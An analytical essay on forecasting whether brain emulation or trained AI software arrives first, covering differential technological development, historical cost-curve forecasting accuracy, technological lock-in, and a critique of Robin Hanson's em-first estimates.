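# Which Technology Comes First: Relative Progress in Forecasts of Advanced AI

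## Why forecasts of advanced AI depend on which technology comes first

Engineers might copy human minds into computers, or they might write and train software that is not based on any particular mind. Either approach might produce machines that do the mental work of people. Many forecasts of how advanced AI will affect the world assume, explicitly or implicitly, that one of these technologies will arrive first, and much of what they predict follows from that assumption.

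In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson considers what would happen if brain emulation came first. An emulated brain, or "em", would be enough like a person to do almost any human job, and anyone with spare hardware could run another copy. In Klein's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson expects all humans to retire, collectively rich, while em wages fall until they barely cover the cost of existing. Ems would also face unfamiliar safety problems. Most would fear the theft of their own minds, because a thief could enslave or torture a copy.

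Suppose instead that AI software arrives before ems. Hanson grants in the same interview that humans can keep many jobs alongside machines very different from themselves, since each will be better at some things. But this holds only while there are still many tasks that humans do better than software. Once few remain, income is still distributed differently than in the em world, because a program's earnings go to its owner, while an em earns a wage, however low. The two scenarios differ less clearly in speed. In Hanson's scenario, the em economy doubles every few weeks, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive very rapid technological development too.

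The safety problem changes more with which technology comes first. Hanson told the journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that ems inherit the desires evolution gave humans, while programmers can encode the desires of a program they write directly. That contrast fits hand-written software better than today's leading AI systems, whose developers train them and cannot simply write the desires in. So if AI comes first, people have to solve alignment early. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes this as designing a system whose own motives make it safe, or at least keep it from pursuing goals hostile to human flourishing. If ems come first, they start with human motives, both good and bad, that people already know.

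### The routes and what each would have to achieve

A *route* is a technical way of reaching advanced AI. The usual goal is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work humans can. Forecasters define AGI differently, so a date for AGI means little without the forecaster's definition.

*Programmed AI* is AI that people build by writing or training software, without copying a particular brain. Its most successful branch is machine learning, in which developers take a program with many adjustable numbers and run a procedure that changes those numbers until the program's output fits a set of examples or earns a high score, instead of writing the rules for a task themselves. Developers would not need to know how the brain does mental work to reach AGI this way, but training would have to produce competence at nearly all such work, including long projects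 and jobs with few good examples.

*Whole brain emulation* means a computer model of a particular brain, also called an upload or an em, that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Hanson explained the idea to Horgan with the example of someone who wants to run an old program on a new computer. One approach is to watch the program and write something that behaves similarly. The other is to make the new computer imitate the old one, so that the old program runs as before and nobody has to understand it. Doing this for brains requires cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and a signal-processing model for every kind of brain cell. All three are necessary, so the date of emulation depends on whichever is ready last. Horgan asked how engineers could emulate an organ that scientists cannot explain. Hanson answered that they need to know only how each cell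 type processes signals, not why this works at higher levels of organisation. Much of the disagreement about emulation is about whether that is enough.

*Neuromorphic AI* borrows principles or partial models from the brain without copying a particular person's brain. Its builders would have to find out which features of the brain produce its abilities and reproduce those features in a machine. This would require more understanding of the brain than emulation would, but not a complete scan.

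Progress towards one of these technologies can also bring another closer, a link called *technology coupling*. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the most relevant example: people who set out to build brain emulations may end up with neuromorphic AI instead. Where such a link exists, money spent on one technology also advances the other, and a forecast that treats the two as independent will go wrong.

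### Rate, order and desirability

Arguments about which technology comes first tend to conflate three claims, though a person can accept any one of them and reject the others without contradiction. The claims are that technology A is improving faster than technology B (*rate*), that A will reach a given threshold before B does (*order*), and that A ought to arrive before B (*desirability*).

*Differential technological progress* is one technology improving faster than another over the same period. The term does not imply that either technology should improve faster.

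A difference in rate does not settle the order, because the technologies may start from different places. Take an invented measure of performance on which a score of 100 counts as arrival. Technology A scores 10 today and doubles every two years. Technology B scores only 0.1 but doubles every year. Something that starts at level *s* and doubles every *d* years reaches level *L* after

*d* × log₂(*L*/*s*) years.

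A needs about 3.3 doublings, which take 6.6 years, while B needs about ten, which take ten years. B therefore arrives more than three years after A, even though it improves faster throughout.

If the threshold is above 1,000, B reaches it first instead. B catches up with A after a little over thirteen years, when both score 1,000, and leads from then on.

| Score that counts as arrival | A arrives after | B arrives after | First |
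|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 years | 10.0 years | A |
| 10,000 | 19.9 years | 16.6 years | B |

Which technology comes first depends on where each one starts, how high the threshold is, and whether their rates of improvement hold, as well as on which is improving faster. Disagreements about what counts as human-level AI are therefore partly disagreements about which technology will come first.

Real technologies are harder to compare than those in the table. Brain scanning and machine learning share no scale, so a 30% gain in scanner resolution can't be meaningfully compared with a 30% gain in a test score. To compare them, a forecaster has to estimate how far each still has to go and convert that into years, and this estimate is usually more uncertain than the measured trend. Rates of progress also change. Sandberg notes that performance often follows an S-curve, in which a technology improves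 little despite heavy investment, then grows exponentially, then flattens as it nears its limits. A technology that has progressed slowly in recent years may therefore be about to improve quickly.

People arguing about whether safeguards can keep pace with AI sometimes make a related mistake by assuming that if regulators are slow, the gap between capability and control must be widening. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines τ_AI as the typical interval between deployments of important new capabilities, and τ_response as the time people need to assess them and respond adequately. If τ_AI is shorter than τ_response, new capabilities arrive faster than responses to them. The gap may still not widen, because the changes may be small, existing restrictions may already cover them, or a developer may hold a system back until the controls are ready. The gap widens when capability grows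 faster than control, which the paper writes as dC_AI/dt > dC_control/dt.

Someone who thinks that A ought to come first has to say what each order would lead to and which result is better. For the claim to guide action, someone also has to be able to change the order. A trend line is not enough to establish any of these points.

### Differential technological development

*Differential technological development* is the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones to change the order in which they arrive. It belongs with the claims about desirability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 in *Existential Risks*, a paper on disasters that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

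Bostrom argues that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, where a single breach could be fatal. People do, however, have some power over how quickly technologies develop, and potentially over the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore recommends delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this means developing vaccines, drugs and sensors quickly while delaying biological weapons. He considers a development that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes it.

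Bostrom also applies the test to AI. He wants superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, which could build objects to atomic precision. His reason is that superintelligence would help with the dangers of nanotechnology by shortening the time between the first dangerous devices and adequate defences, while nanotechnology would do little about the dangers of superintelligence. He allows one main exception. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so it might usefully come earlier if it matters that superintelligence comes through uploading rather than through AI.

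Twenty years later, Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues, including Sandberg, developed the idea in *Differential technology development* (2022). Sandberg's chapter credits the idea to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), but the 2002 paper already has both the name and the argument. The 2022 paper proposes influencing the relative timing of technologies so that some reduce the risks of others. It makes central a point Bostrom had added after an "especially", that a technology's effect on the risks of another matters more than whether it is good or bad in itself. Sandberg sorts the helpful technologies by how they work. A safety technology modifies the risky one, as the code locks on nuclear weapons did from the 1960s. A defensive technology reduces the damage without changing the risky one, and a substitute delivers the same benefit with less risk, as solar power can when it replaces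 fossil fuels.

Sandberg uses counterfactuals to argue that the order of inventions matters even if everything gets invented in the end. Nothing obvious required vaccines to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come before, he argues, the New World would have escaped its great pandemics. If space rockets had preceded nuclear weapons, people might have settled off the planet before anyone could wage nuclear war. These thought experiments cannot be checked, but they show that the same inventions can be more or less dangerous depending on their order.

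The policy works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can shift its timing. Foresight has sometimes failed. Soviet military censors saw no reason to keep Pyotr Ufimtsev's 1960s work on radar reflection out of the open literature, and American engineers then used it for the stealth bomber. Dangers are easier to foresee when they follow from a technology's defining feature, such as the enormous energy of nuclear reactions. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan and Apollo projects brought their goals forward by a decade or more, but they are bad models because they consumed a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a better precedent. Sustained support carried it through the years when it could not compete, and the price of a module fell by about 20% with each doubling of the total volume shipped. Slowing a technology down is harder, though Bostrom is somewhat too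 pessimistic about bans. No ban in Sandberg's survey was completely effective, but treaties against blinding lasers and military weather modification came before those weapons were in serious use, and neither has become a normal part of war. Sandbrink et al. renamed the principle in a peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), but kept both speeding technologies up and slowing them down, including the option of halting one altogether.

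AI makes the policy harder to carry out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that safety is harder to measure than capability, so AI systems that automate research may speed up capability more, and a tool that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that faster defence would be enough on its own, because it would have to succeed against every weapon of mass destruction. This is a strong objection to relying only on defence but a weak one to wanting defence sooner, and the paper accepts that the approach may avert some risks.

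Differential technological development is a recommendation rather than a forecast, so an unfavourable forecast does not refute it. Someone may expect emulation to arrive long after AI and still argue for funding it. If the policy succeeds, the forecast that prompted it may turn out to be wrong. The recommendation does depend on two other forecasts, that extra money would make the protective technology arrive sooner and that its early arrival would reduce the harm.

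### Scenarios, conditional forecasts and unconditional forecasts

A *scenario* is a detailed account of one possible future, which its author may or may not present as the most likely one. AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, describes a series of dated steps, but readers can't tell from the dates alone how confident the forecasters were in each step. Hanson told Horgan that his em scenario may not happen, and that any scenario with at least a one per cent chance deserves a book.

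A *conditional forecast* describes what would follow if an assumption held, without giving a probability for the assumption. An example is "If emulation comes first, wages will fall to the cost of running an em." An *unconditional forecast* gives a probability or a date for an event without assuming a condition.

A single book can contain all of these, and readers easily carry the confidence of one over to another. Suppose an economist is 80% sure that wages would collapse if emulation came first, and gives emulation a 10% chance of coming first. The chance of a collapse by that path is 8%. A colleague who agrees about the economics but gives emulation a 50% chance of coming first gets 40%. They disagree only about neuroscience and computing, so arguing about labour markets won't resolve their disagreement. Strong evidence that AI will arrive first would reduce both the 8% and the 40% almost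 to zero without changing the 80%.

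## How well relative technological progress could be predicted in the past

Predicting whether AI or brain emulation will arrive first means predicting their relative progress. People made similar predictions about many earlier technologies, and researchers have now collected enough old cost records to test how well a simple method would have done. The records suggest that a forecaster could often have told which of two existing technologies would improve faster over the next decade or two. It was much harder to predict when one would overtake the other.

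### Cost curves checked against the past

A cost curve tracks the inflation-adjusted price of one unit of a technology, such as one transistor or one watt of solar capacity. Forecasters mostly extend such curves with one of two rules. Under the general form of *Moore's law*, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under *Wright's law*, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the number of units ever made doubles.

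*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six rules of this kind on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each year in a technology's record, the researchers fitted every rule to the earlier data only and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best. Moore's law was close behind because the output of most technologies had grown roughly exponentially, and in that case the two rules make the same forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their errors are usually in the same direction and of similar size, so averaging the two forecasts gains little. A more elaborate rule that combined the two laws fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as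 much between technologies as between rules.

In the next large test, *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) examined how much confidence such forecasts deserve. They started with 66 technologies, kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make extrapolation useless. Some differences between technologies lasted a very long time. The price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no trend. Solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, while American nuclear electricity, which started at about the same time, became two or three times more expensive.

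These results make forecasting look somewhat easier than it was. Farmer and Lafond picked the 53 improving technologies by looking at each one's whole record, which a forecaster at the start would not have had. Nuclear power is among the 13 they left out, and few people in the 1950s would have expected that. The database also contains only technologies that people went on making and pricing for years. A technology that failed in the laboratory left no cost curve, so wrong forecasts about it cannot be counted.

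### How quickly the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of cost as a *random walk with drift*. Each year it changes by an average amount μ, which is negative for an improving technology, plus a random shock with standard deviation σ:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

The shocks accumulate, because each year starts from wherever the last one ended. The forecaster doesn't know μ and has to estimate it as the average of the last *m* yearly changes. For a forecast τ years ahead, the variance of the error is then

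σ²(τ + τ²/*m*).

The τ inside the bracket comes from future shocks. The τ²/*m* comes from error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. With 20 years of data, the two terms are equal at a horizon of 20 years, and beyond that the drift error matters more.

In a hypothetical case, technology A costs ten times as much as technology B, but the natural logarithm of A's cost falls by 0.15 more each year. Assume that σ is 0.15 for both, which is Farmer and Lafond's estimate for solar modules, that *m* is 20, and that the errors are independent. The natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so A's cost should fall to the level of B's after 2.3/0.15, or about 15 years.

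At 20 years, the central forecast puts A ahead by 20 × 0.15 − 2.3 = 0.7. The variance of the error is 0.15² × (20 + 20) = 0.9 for each technology and 1.8 for the difference between them, so the standard deviation of the difference is 1.34. A's expected lead is only about half a standard deviation, so A has about a 70% chance of being cheaper. Even five years after the expected crossing, there is a 30% chance that it has not happened or has reversed.

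By the same calculation, there is about a 99% chance that A's cost will have fallen by a larger percentage than B's after 20 years. The forecaster can therefore be nearly certain that A's cost will fall faster but still quite unsure whether it will have caught up with B's by then.

| Years ahead | A has improved more than B | A is cheaper than B | A is cheaper, if shocks carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
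| 10 | 97% | 16% | 23% |
| 15 | 98% | 48% | 49% |
| 20 | 99% | 70% | 65% |
| 30 | 99% | 88% | 81% |

The simple model is too optimistic because it assumes that each year's shock is independent of the one before. Farmer and Lafond reject this assumption. A year of unusually slow progress tends to be followed by another, and the squared errors of real forecasts were about twice what independent shocks would produce. Allowing for this dependence, as the last column does, lowers the chance that A is cheaper at 20 years to 65% but raises the chance of an early overtaking, at ten years, from 16% to 23%.

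Real cases differ from the example in other ways too. Fast-improving technologies tend to improve more erratically. In Farmer and Lafond's data, σ rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, so the technologies most likely to overtake a rival are also those whose timing is least certain. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress was also slightly slower than predicted on average, although Farmer and Lafond had few technologies with records long enough to test this. Shared shocks make relative progress easier to predict. If A and B both depend on computer chips, a decade of slow progress in chips delays both, and part of the error cancels when the forecaster compares them.

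### Forecasting without a long cost record

Most technologies have no cost record long enough to use, so Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, estimated improvement rates from patents instead. They divided more than five million American patents into 1,757 technological fields and scored how central each field's patents are in the citation network, from 0 to 1. A central patent lies on many of the citation paths that connect earlier inventions with later ones. Fields whose patents are more central tend to improve faster, possibly because they can borrow more from advances elsewhere.

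To turn centrality into a rate, Singh and colleagues used 30 technologies whose improvement researchers had already measured. Apart from a correction for averaging on a logarithmic scale, their equation is

rate = e^(6.217*X* − 4.974),

where *X* is the average centrality of a field's patents. A field that scores 0.5 gets an estimated improvement of about 15% a year, and one that scores 0.6 gets about 29%. The estimates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for managing client-server networks.

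With a spread that wide, the method can probably separate the top of the list from the bottom, but it is much less useful for comparing two fields near each other. Centrality has a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the measured rate, so it accounts for about 64% of the variation among the 30 technologies. The highest estimates are especially hard to check because most of them are for software fields, where, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, hardly anyone has measured performance over time.

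Even a correct long-run rate does little to predict when the improvements will come. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) tracked the best available electronic components through 1.74 million catalogue records. In 29 capabilities they studied closely, 49 of the 63 bursts of substantial improvement lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with a jump, an average of 79% of the total gain came in the first year.

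They then tried to predict the jumps across 204 capabilities. One model used only four facts about each capability's past, and another added twenty indicators of what manufacturers were selling and how they were competing. The extra indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. When the larger model put the chance of a jump between 30% and 40%, a jump followed only 10% of the time, although it made just 40 such forecasts. Better data on prices and demand might still help, since the catalogues contain no sales figures.

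S-curves have done no better. Progress often looks like an S in hindsight, as Sandberg notes, but a forecaster early in the curve has to guess where it will flatten. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) fitted S-curves to the number of research papers in technical fields. For most fields the forecasts were about as accurate as those of a simple statistical baseline, but for a minority of emerging fields the errors were around a hundred times larger. This is indirect evidence about technological performance, because the number of papers measures research activity, which may have little to do with how well a technology works. But it fits the general problem that S-curves are least reliable for young technologies, where a forecast would be most useful.

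Expert judgement has a mixed record at best. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) reports that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for decarbonisation. CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, reports the same bias in *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, with methods predicting higher costs than those later observed. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts for American nuclear power erred in the opposite direction, for several decades putting its cost at about a third of what it turned out to be. Anyone who used these forecasts to compare solar with nuclear power would have been too pessimistic about solar and too optimistic about nuclear, and both errors would have skewed the comparison in nuclear's favour.

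Attempts to pick breakthroughs have also gone badly. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges the forecasts of MIT's *Technology Review* to be poor and suggests that the magazine probably paid too much attention to new science. It recommends instead watching for technologies that are already improving quickly, as integrated circuits did for decades. This is sensible advice for choosing among existing technologies, but it excludes any that has not started improving.

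### Curves that cross once, repeatedly or never

Solar power has overtaken wind power on construction cost. In 1980, a kilowatt of solar capacity cost more than ten times as much to build as a kilowatt of wind capacity. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) found, using data from more than 60 countries, that solar now costs slightly less on average. Solar investment costs fell by about 12% a year and wind's by about 3%. At those rates, closing a tenfold gap takes roughly 24 years, and the gap in 1980 was larger.

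Even for solar and wind, the date when one becomes cheaper than the other depends on whether cost is measured per kilowatt of capacity or per unit of electricity, so a question about which is ahead has to specify the measure. A kilowatt of wind capacity typically produces about twice as much electricity in a year as a kilowatt of solar capacity, so solar can become cheaper to build well before it becomes cheaper per unit of electricity.

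Baumgärtner and Farmer also show why a steady trend may not last. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, including installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades. As turbines become cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually to level off near $35. They expect solar to reach about $8, because its module costs and other costs have both been falling.

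That solar figure assumes that cost falls with time. If it falls with production instead, the estimate for 2050 rises to between $12 and $15, because installation can't keep growing at its current rate. At that rate, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. The two rules give the same forecast only while production grows exponentially, and Baumgärtner and Farmer still consider the best way to forecast an open question.

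The solar and wind curves roughly fit a common picture in which a new technology starts out worse than an old one, improves along an S-curve, passes it once and stays ahead. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested this picture on 14 technologies from four markets in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005). They found long periods of little improvement followed by sudden jumps. The performance curves of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes not at all.

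Repeated crossings are consistent with the random-walk model, because two random walks that are close together will often swap places several times before the difference in drift separates them. But the crossings show that the first one isn't always final. The long flat stretches fit the model less well, though a jump in the best product on sale may look much smoother in an industry's average cost.

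Old technologies can also improve when a new one threatens them. After electric bulbs came onto the market, for example, Carl Auer von Welsbach's gas mantle produced far more light from the same gas, and gas lighting remained a serious competitor for years. Historians call this the sailing-ship effect, after the claim that competition from steam made sailing ships better. Sandro Mendonça's 2013 reassessment questions whether steam really caused those improvements. Rebecca Henderson's 1995 study of the optical method for printing circuits on chips shows only that the method kept improving well past the limits engineers repeatedly expected.

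If an incumbent responds in this way, the forecaster can't treat the two rates as independent. Suppose that in the invented example, B improves 0.05 a year faster once A becomes a threat. A's advantage then falls from 0.15 to 0.10 a year. If this happens at the start, the expected time to the crossing rises from 15 years to 23.

### Lock-in

The discussion so far has treated a technology's improvement as independent of its adoption. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, considers what happens when adoption drives improvement. In its simplest example, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. B would be worth more than A if each had more than thirty adopters. But each new adopter picks A because it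 is worth more at the time, so nobody ever adopts B. A forecaster who looked at the record would see A improving and B not improving, even though B had the greater potential.

Arthur's main model adds people with different tastes. Suppose that half of them value A by 10 more than B, that the other half have the opposite preference, and that each earlier adopter makes a technology worth 1 more to everybody. People arrive in random order, and at first each picks their favourite. Once one technology leads by 11 users, even those who prefer the other one join the leader, and the market is locked in. This takes 121 adoptions on average. Which technology wins depends on who happens to arrive early. Someone who knew every preference and payoff, but not the order of arrival, could give each technology only a 50% chance at the start, but could predict every choice after lock-in.

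The model depends on adoption causing improvement, which a cost curve alone cannot establish. The Second World War is a better test, because governments raised production for military reasons and not because costs had fallen. Singh and colleagues cite a study of wartime military goods that attributes roughly half of the fall in costs to accumulated production and half to the passage of time. This suggests that early adoption gives a real advantage, though a smaller one than Wright's law alone would imply. It also gives some support to differential technological development, since buying more of a protective technology should make it cheaper sooner.

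Robin Cowan applied Arthur's theory to nuclear power in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990). In the early 1950s, engineers had several workable reactor designs. Some used ordinary water, called light water, to cool the reactor and slow its neutrons. Others used heavy water, or graphite with gas cooling. The United States Navy developed light-water reactors because they were compact enough for submarines, a reason that had little to do with whether they would make the best power stations. When the American government wanted a civilian plant quickly, it built one at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, from a naval design. Manufacturers then sold light-water plants at fixed prices and accepted losses to build the market. By the time the rival designs were ready to compete, the industry had far more experience with light water. France abandoned its own gas-cooled design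 for light water at the end of the 1960s.

A forecaster in 1950 who compared the designs only as power stations could easily have picked the wrong one, because the decisive event was a choice about submarines. Cowan also reports a view among engineers that light water was the inferior technology. This is harder to establish, because the other designs never received as much development and nobody knows how good they would have become. Lock-in was also incomplete, since Canada kept building heavy-water reactors and exported some. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue more generally that lasting lock-in to a clearly worse technology should be rare, because somebody can profit by paying for the better alternative's early losses. Their argument is weaker for nuclear reactors, which are expensive to try.

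Light-water power became more expensive in the United States, partly because people demanded safer plants, whereas in Arthur's model experience would have made it cheaper. Light water kept its lead over rival reactors even as nuclear power as a whole lost ground to other energy sources.

Lock-in makes past rates of improvement harder for forecasters to interpret. A technology may have improved slowly because it was a poor idea or because few people worked on it, and its cost curve looks much the same in both cases. This matters when comparing routes to AI, because machine learning now attracts far more investment than competing approaches.

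### Technologies with no record

All of this evidence comes from technologies that already existed and whose performance people could measure in a stable unit. Nagy and colleagues included only technologies that had one in their database. Electricity is close to ideal, because a kilowatt-hour is the same whether it comes from coal or sunlight. Farmer and Lafond give television sets as a bad example, because a modern set does much more than an old one, so the fall in price understates the progress.

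Relative progress is much harder to predict for brain emulation and AI than for television sets, because the two share no scale. AI at least has a record of test scores and computing costs, but nobody has emulated a human brain, so there is no price to plot. Forecasters have to rely on judgement, as Hanson does when he extrapolates past AI progress.

Forecasters can plot progress in the parts of a brain emulation project, such as computing power and scanning resolution. But wind power shows that improving one part of a technology may not lower its overall cost. Emulation also needs working models of brain cells, for which there is no cost curve. Emulation and AI developed without it both use computers, so cheaper computing would help both and might do little to determine which comes first.

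The random-walk formula can't give an error range for the date of a completed human brain emulation. Its error depends on *m*, the number of yearly changes in cost that the forecaster has observed. For a completed emulation, *m* is zero, so τ²/*m* has no finite value, and any error range has to come from judgement.

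## Robin Hanson's forecast that brain emulation comes before AI

Hanson has argued since 1994 that people may be able to copy a brain before they can build anything as capable by other means. He had no cost trend for emulation to extrapolate, so he relied on what people would need to understand to build each technology and on what AI researchers told him about progress in their own fields.

### The argument for emulation first

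Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, argues that brain research may progress slowly compared with other science because the brain is among the most complex systems known, and that designing an intelligent machine from scratch may be just as hard. He bases this on his impression from nine years of AI research and notes that many AI researchers disagree. Meanwhile, computers keep getting cheaper, so engineers could have machines with the computing power of a brain well before anyone knows how to program them to think as well as a person.

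Emulation avoids this problem because engineers could move a mind to a computer while understanding only its smallest working units, such as synapses and cells. Hanson argues that each unit has a limited number of internal states and ways of affecting its neighbours, so a good-enough model of it must exist, though it may be hard to find. Small errors in the model should not matter much, since real brains keep working through small disturbances. As long as no AI could replace people, human labour would stay valuable, so investors would pay for uploads as soon as they could do useful work.

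The paper is a conditional forecast, as its title suggests. Hanson calls the scenario "rather likely" but gives no dates, and his argument doesn't establish that emulation will come before AI. Porting a mind probably takes less understanding than designing one, but the scans and cell models it requires could arrive later than AI even if intelligence is harder to understand than cells.

Hanson counts statistical methods as part of ordinary AI, so his forecast covers machine learning. But his argument from complexity is mainly about design, and people who train a system don't have to work out each of its abilities first. This looks like the largest gap in the argument, and it was easier to overlook in 1994 than now.

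In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects cheap emulations within perhaps a century, with other kinds of AI less than halfway to human level when emulations arrive. People will see emulation coming if computers or scanning are the last requirement to be ready, but the first working emulation may take the world by surprise if cell models are ready last.

Hanson says on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that his estimate of a century isn't central. Ems could take many centuries and still come first, because at past rates of progress AI built by the usual methods would take even longer. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how he measured those past rates.

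### How Hanson estimated past progress in AI

The measurement comes from Hanson's August 2012 blog post, *AI Progress Estimate*. Hanson had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, and had just attended a conference on probability in AI after two decades away from the field. He guessed that the areas he knew best had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, which is the source of the "two to four centuries" in his later work.

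He went on collecting answers until 2017, mostly by asking experts he met at talks and workshops. He asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could pick out a successful area with hindsight. The answers varied a great deal:

| Expert | Field | Progress in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell (2012) | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticeable |
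| Murray Shanahan (2012) | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticeable |
| Claire Cardie (2013) | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given |
| Boi Faltings (2013) | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given |
| Aaron Dollar (2014) | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| Francesca Rossi (2015) | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| Henry Kautz (2016) | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |

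Every report of acceleration came in 2014 or later. Three of the four experts who reported it, including Kautz, said it had begun only in the previous few years, which puts the start between about 2011 and 2013. Machine learning with large neural networks began to spread through the field around that time. Hanson extrapolated from a twenty-year average, which gives little weight to such a recent change.

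AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compares Hanson's sample of about 15 people with a 2016 survey that asked machine-learning researchers a similar question. The same simple extrapolation gives a median of 372 years from 2020 for Hanson's experts, but only 36 years for the 107 usable answers to the larger survey. Hanson suggested that the results differ because he asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Experience explains part of the difference. Answers from researchers with under ten years in their field imply 24 years, and answers from those with twenty years or more imply 142. But 142 is still far below 372, and it comes from just eight people. Two-thirds of respondents to the 2016 survey said that progress was speeding up.

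The meaning of "10% of the way" is also unclear. Suppose a program's score on some test doubles every five years, rising from 1 to 16 in twenty years, and people score 160. The program has come about a tenth of the way. Simple extrapolation gives around 180 years for the rest, but if the score keeps doubling, the rest takes only 17. Hanson treats the percentages as equal steps on a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth looks like steady progress. If the experts were thinking of the ordinary gap between machine and human performance, his estimate of two to four centuries could be far too long.

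### Would AI follow within hours?

Some of Hanson's readers accepted that emulation would come first but thought it would hardly matter. They expected fast, cheap ems to do AI research so quickly that AI would appear a few hours later, ending the age of em almost as soon as it began. Hanson responds in the same blog post by measuring time in economic doublings instead of years.

Hanson grants that ems would speed up AI research, because they would speed up the whole economy. Growth today comes mainly from innovation, so he treats each doubling of the economy as an equal step in innovation and assumes that AI research advances at the same pace as other fields. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so AI that is three centuries away at the current pace is twenty doublings away. If ems arrive halfway through that period, ten doublings remain, and an em economy that doubles every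 month would complete them in ten months.

Hanson argues that typical ems would run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into each doubling. Although ten months is a short time for a human, ems would therefore experience at least ten centuries of cultural change before AI arrived, which he thinks is long enough to justify a book.

The result depends on two quantities. Let *r* be the speed of AI research relative to other innovation, compared with today, so that *r* = 2 means AI research climbs two steps while the average field climbs one. Let *s* be the share of economic growth that comes from innovation, as opposed to simply making more ems and more machines. Each doubling then moves AI research up *r* × *s* steps, and the number of doublings between the first cheap ems and human-level AI is

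*D* = 10/(*r* × *s*).

| *r* | *s* | Doublings before AI | Time at one doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 months |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 months |
| 1 | 1/2 | 20 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1/2 | 10 | 10 months |
| 20 | 1 | 0.5 | About two weeks |

Hanson considers doubling *r* and halving *s*, and neither changes his conclusion much. He does not consider *r* = 20, at which AI arrives after half a doubling, or about fifty years of an em's experience, which is half of one career. Faster overall growth does not change *D*, because it shortens each doubling without changing the number of doublings. Hanson's forecast of a long em era holds only if ems do not speed up AI research much more than they speed up everything else.

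The ten in the formula is also uncertain, because it assumes that AI was three centuries away. If AI was 142 years away at the old pace, as the most experienced respondents in the 2016 survey implied, then reaching it takes about 9.5 doublings, and fewer than five remain when ems arrive halfway. If AI was 36 years away, only 1.2 doublings remain at that point.

### Hanson's reasons for expecting a small speed-up

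Ems would most obviously help AI research in particular by letting researchers look inside a working mind and experiment on it. Hanson doubts that this would even double the relative speed of AI research. Programmers find it very hard to learn from other people's badly organised code, and he expects a brain to be at least as confusing. He also expects computer hardware to improve more slowly, relative to other technologies, than it used to, which would push *r* below 1 because AI has depended heavily on hardware.

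In a more ambitious version of the objection, there are a million of the best AI researchers, each a hundred times as good as the average researcher and running a million times faster than a human. If the world has had only a thousand average AI researchers until now, research would go a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

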